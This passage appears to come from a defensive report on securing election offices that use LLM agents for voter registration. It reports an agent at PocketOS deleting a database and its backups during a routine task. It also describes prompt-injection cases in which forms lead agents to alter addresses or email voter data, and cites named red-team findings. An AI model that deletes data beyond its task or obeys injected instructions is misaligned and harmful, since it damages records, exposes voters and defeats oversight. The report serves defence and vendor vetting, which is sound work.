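*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how access to the source affects error detection, using AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewers checked drafts containing nine financial figures for three companies and could look up a limited number of figures in the companies' official filings. The study tested each limit on 25 drafts with a planted error.

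| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The percentages do not apply to clerks, but they support the view that a reviewer needs the source and that a partial check misses many errors.

The paper also calculates when a full check is worthwhile. If a check takes c minutes, a missed error costs H minutes and a share p of the drafts contain an error, checking everything saves time when:

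p > c ÷ H

The test assigned 3 minutes to each lookup and 10 hours to each missed error, so the threshold was 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. If a clerk took one minute to compare a form and two hours to repair a wrong address later, the threshold would be 1 ÷ 120, or about 0.8%. Counting the harm to a voter who lost the chance to vote would lower the threshold further. Past error rates are a poor guide to p because an attacker can cause errors on forms they choose.

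Checking a random sample works better against large attacks than small ones. If staff check 5% of forms and only one has been altered, they have a 5% chance of examining it. If somebody has altered 100 forms from a registration drive, the chance that staff examine at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, though they would still have to notice the error.

An office could test its review by adding made-up applications with known errors to a training copy of the system and counting how many of the errors staff catch. It could also have clerks type some addresses before they see the software's answer. Both would add work, and there appear to be no published tests of either in an election office.

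Once System B has emailed a neighbour's record, a clerk cannot undo the leak by rejecting its report. To prevent such leaks, the software has to hold each outgoing message until somebody has approved the recipient and the full contents.

### What official guidance asks of offices

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission advises against putting individual voter registration information into AI in its March 2026 guide, but an office can choose not to follow that advice.

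An office that followed the rule literally could not give a completed registration form to an LLM. That would block the main route for injecting instructions through a form, and an AI tool could not leak voter records it never received. But staff could still give an LLM other outside documents, such as a letter about polling places, and these could contain injected instructions. Staff could also break the rule without noticing, through an email program's AI assistant.

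A product that sends applications to an LLM conflicts with the Commission's rule, even under a secure contract, because the list of forbidden information has no exception for paid products. The Commission may have had public chatbots in mind, since it also tells offices to use paid workplace accounts for sensitive work. An office that wants to automate data entry and follow the guide could use ordinary OCR, though the guide does not define AI precisely enough to settle whether every OCR product is allowed.

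The Commission also requires human review of all outputs. For an AI agent, this should include its tool calls as well as the text it shows to staff. The guide does not explain how to apply the rule to actions, probably because its case studies did not involve agents.

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), published in March, says prompt injection is likely a growing threat to state and local governments. The center's release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), lists the report's main recommendations. The release says attackers carried out the report's examples in the real world, while Help Net Security describes several of them as proofs of concept, but the recommendations make sense in either case.

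In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Editing a voter roll falls outside that limit because it is sensitive and not low-risk. The table compares the three sets of advice.

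| Subject | U.S. Election Assistance Commission | Center for Internet Security | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Never enter voter registration information | List what AI tools can reach, and give them only the access they need | Use agents only for non-sensitive tasks |
| Human review | Review every output | Approve code execution and high-impact changes, such as erasing data | Approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse |
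| Records | Document prompts and outputs | Review logs regularly | Keep logs where agents cannot alter them |
| Prompt injection | Not mentioned | The main subject | One of several risks |

An office could follow the Center's advice and still let an agent change one address without approval, if the office did not consider that change "high-impact". Under the joint advice, designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent. An election office should require approval for every change to the roll.

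The Center's access inventory would help an office find risks that its AI policy missed. Staff would list each AI tool and the inboxes, folders, databases and outside addresses it can reach. They could then look for tools that both read text from strangers and have access to voter records. The Center also recommends including AI in security tests, which could use made-up voters and a copy of the roll.

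Three US agencies issued further advice in October 2026. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the advice contains ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting one. But it may not formally cover injected instructions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites a security company's expert who says that the definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The expert objects to this exclusion because investigators often cannot tell at first why an agent acted. An election office can use the same procedures whether or not prompt injection caused the action.

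### Records for finding and reversing a change

Staff need the form to prove that the roll contains the wrong address. Federal law requires officials to keep registration papers for 22 months after a federal election. An office that receives a form by email should keep the original file as well as an image of the page, because the image would not preserve hidden text. The office should store the original file where no AI assistant can retrieve it.

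A useful change log links each update to the form, the values the model returned, the tool call, the old and new entries in the roll, and the clerk who approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an entry made by an authorised agent can look legitimate even when an outsider caused it. The log should also include actions the software refused. If an agent processing an address change tried to send an email, the refusal would give staff a reason to examine the form.

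The agent must not be able to edit these records. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports federal advice to keep logs on a separate, tamper-protected system and watch for abnormal outgoing traffic. That alert concerned attackers who use AI agents, but the same precautions would help with an office's own agent. An LLM that staff use to summarise the logs should have no tools, because it may also read the injected instruction.

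Limits on bulk changes can stop some attacks before staff read the logs. Software could pause if an agent made far more updates than usual or moved many voters to one address. Students moving into a new residence could also trigger the second limit, so staff would have to review the pause. Neither limit would detect a single false address. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes a similar warning sign for leaks, an unusual rise in the amount of text an AI system processes. A leak of one record would probably not cause a noticeable rise.

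Backups are most useful after widespread damage. Restoring the whole roll to its state three weeks earlier would remove one false address but also erase three weeks of legitimate registrations and updates. To undo a single change, staff should restore the old value from the log.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asks election offices whether they keep backups offline and have tested them. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Election Administration* (2024) recommends keeping critical records on separate systems or on paper. Separation matters because an AI agent can delete backups it has access to. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted both a production database and its backups during a routine task. Prompt injection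 did not cause the deletion, but an injected instruction could exploit the same access.

### Notices, lookup pages and provisional ballots

Voters can catch errors that staff miss. After an address change, the office can send a notice to the old address as well as the new one, because an attacker may have chosen the new one. Many states also let voters look up their registration online, but this helps only those who check in time to correct the record.

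Under the National Voter Registration Act, if the roll shows that a voter has moved but the voter affirms that they still live at the old address, officials must let them vote at the polling place for that address. The Act does not cover Idaho, Minnesota, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Wisconsin or Wyoming. This protection also does little for someone who was waiting for a mail ballot and learns too late that it went elsewhere.

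The Help America Vote Act requires most states to offer a provisional ballot to a voter who claims to be registered and eligible but is not on the list. Officials set the ballot aside and count it if they find that the voter was eligible under state law. If an agent has deleted the registration, officials may need the office's logs, backups and stored forms to decide, and without those records the vote might not be counted. Some states also reject provisional ballots cast in the wrong precinct.

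The federal National Voter Registration Act bars an office from removing someone from the roll for moving to another jurisdiction unless the voter confirms the move in writing, or fails to answer a notice and then does not vote in two federal general elections. The Act also requires states to finish systematic removal programmes at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election.

The software has to enforce these rules, because an agent with permission to cancel registrations could otherwise break them in seconds. The Act makes an exception for voters who ask to be removed, and an injected instruction could make the software falsely report such a request. A clerk should therefore see the signed request before cancelling the registration.

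### One altered address and one leaked batch

Suppose an injected instruction leads System C to change a neighbour's address ten weeks before an election. In another office, an injected instruction leads System B to email 200 voters' identity numbers to an outsider. The safeguards would help at different times.

| When | Safeguard | Altered address | Leaked numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Clerk approval | Stops it if the clerk compares the form with the record | Stops it if the software holds the email |
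| Within minutes | Limits on volume | Probably miss a single update | Can stop it if they block the search or the email |
| Within days | Log review | Can find the mismatch with the form | Can identify the affected voters |
| Within weeks | Notice to the old address | Can alert the neighbour | Does not detect it |
| Before the deadline | Online lookup | Helps if the neighbour checks | Does not detect it |
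| On election day | Affirmation or provisional ballot | May save the vote | Does not detect it |

Staff can correct the neighbour's address whenever they discover the error, though after the election it may be too late for that vote. They cannot recover the leaked numbers once the email has gone, and can only cut off the agent's access, preserve the evidence, contact the authorities and warn the affected voters. CISA advises offices to contact it or law enforcement immediately after unauthorised access to voter data.

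Someone could also use the leaked numbers to get a forged form past the rebuilt system's search. The office may therefore need to confirm later address changes for those 200 voters separately, for example by contacting them at their old address.

### Questions for a vendor

A vendor should be able to answer these questions in writing and demonstrate the answers on a test system. Each question addresses a failure found in an experiment, a product or a published design.

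1. **Does an LLM read the form, and which exact model is it?** Results for a developer's best model may not apply to a cheaper one, such as Claude Haiku 5.5.
2. **Which records and fields can the software read, and what can it change or send?** The reach of the agent's query tool determined what SalesBleed could steal.
3. **Does each form get a fresh context?** In the tests of AgentSys, instructions that entered an agent's context early had more chances to affect later steps.
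4. **What enforces the permitted answers?** The Arizona State University flow relies on the wording of its prompt.
5. **Does the clerk see each value beside the matching part of the form?** The Spanish assistant sometimes took an applicant's income from the wrong document.
6. **How often do repeated, adaptive attacks on scanned forms succeed?** Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded far more often when the attacker could try repeatedly.
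7. **How many honest forms do the defences delay or misread?** Marking untrusted text made the Spanish assistant much less accurate on honest applications.
8. **Where can the software send data, and who checks that list?** ForcedLeak used an approved web address that had expired.
9. **If there are several agents, do they send each other free text?** In a test of agents that each ran CaMeL, an injected instruction spread this way.
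10. **Can the software alter its logs or delete its backups?** The PocketOS agent had enough access to delete backups.
11. **How soon will the vendor report a flaw, and can staff switch the AI off and process forms by hand?** A fix as slow as the one for ForcedLeak could come after a registration deadline.
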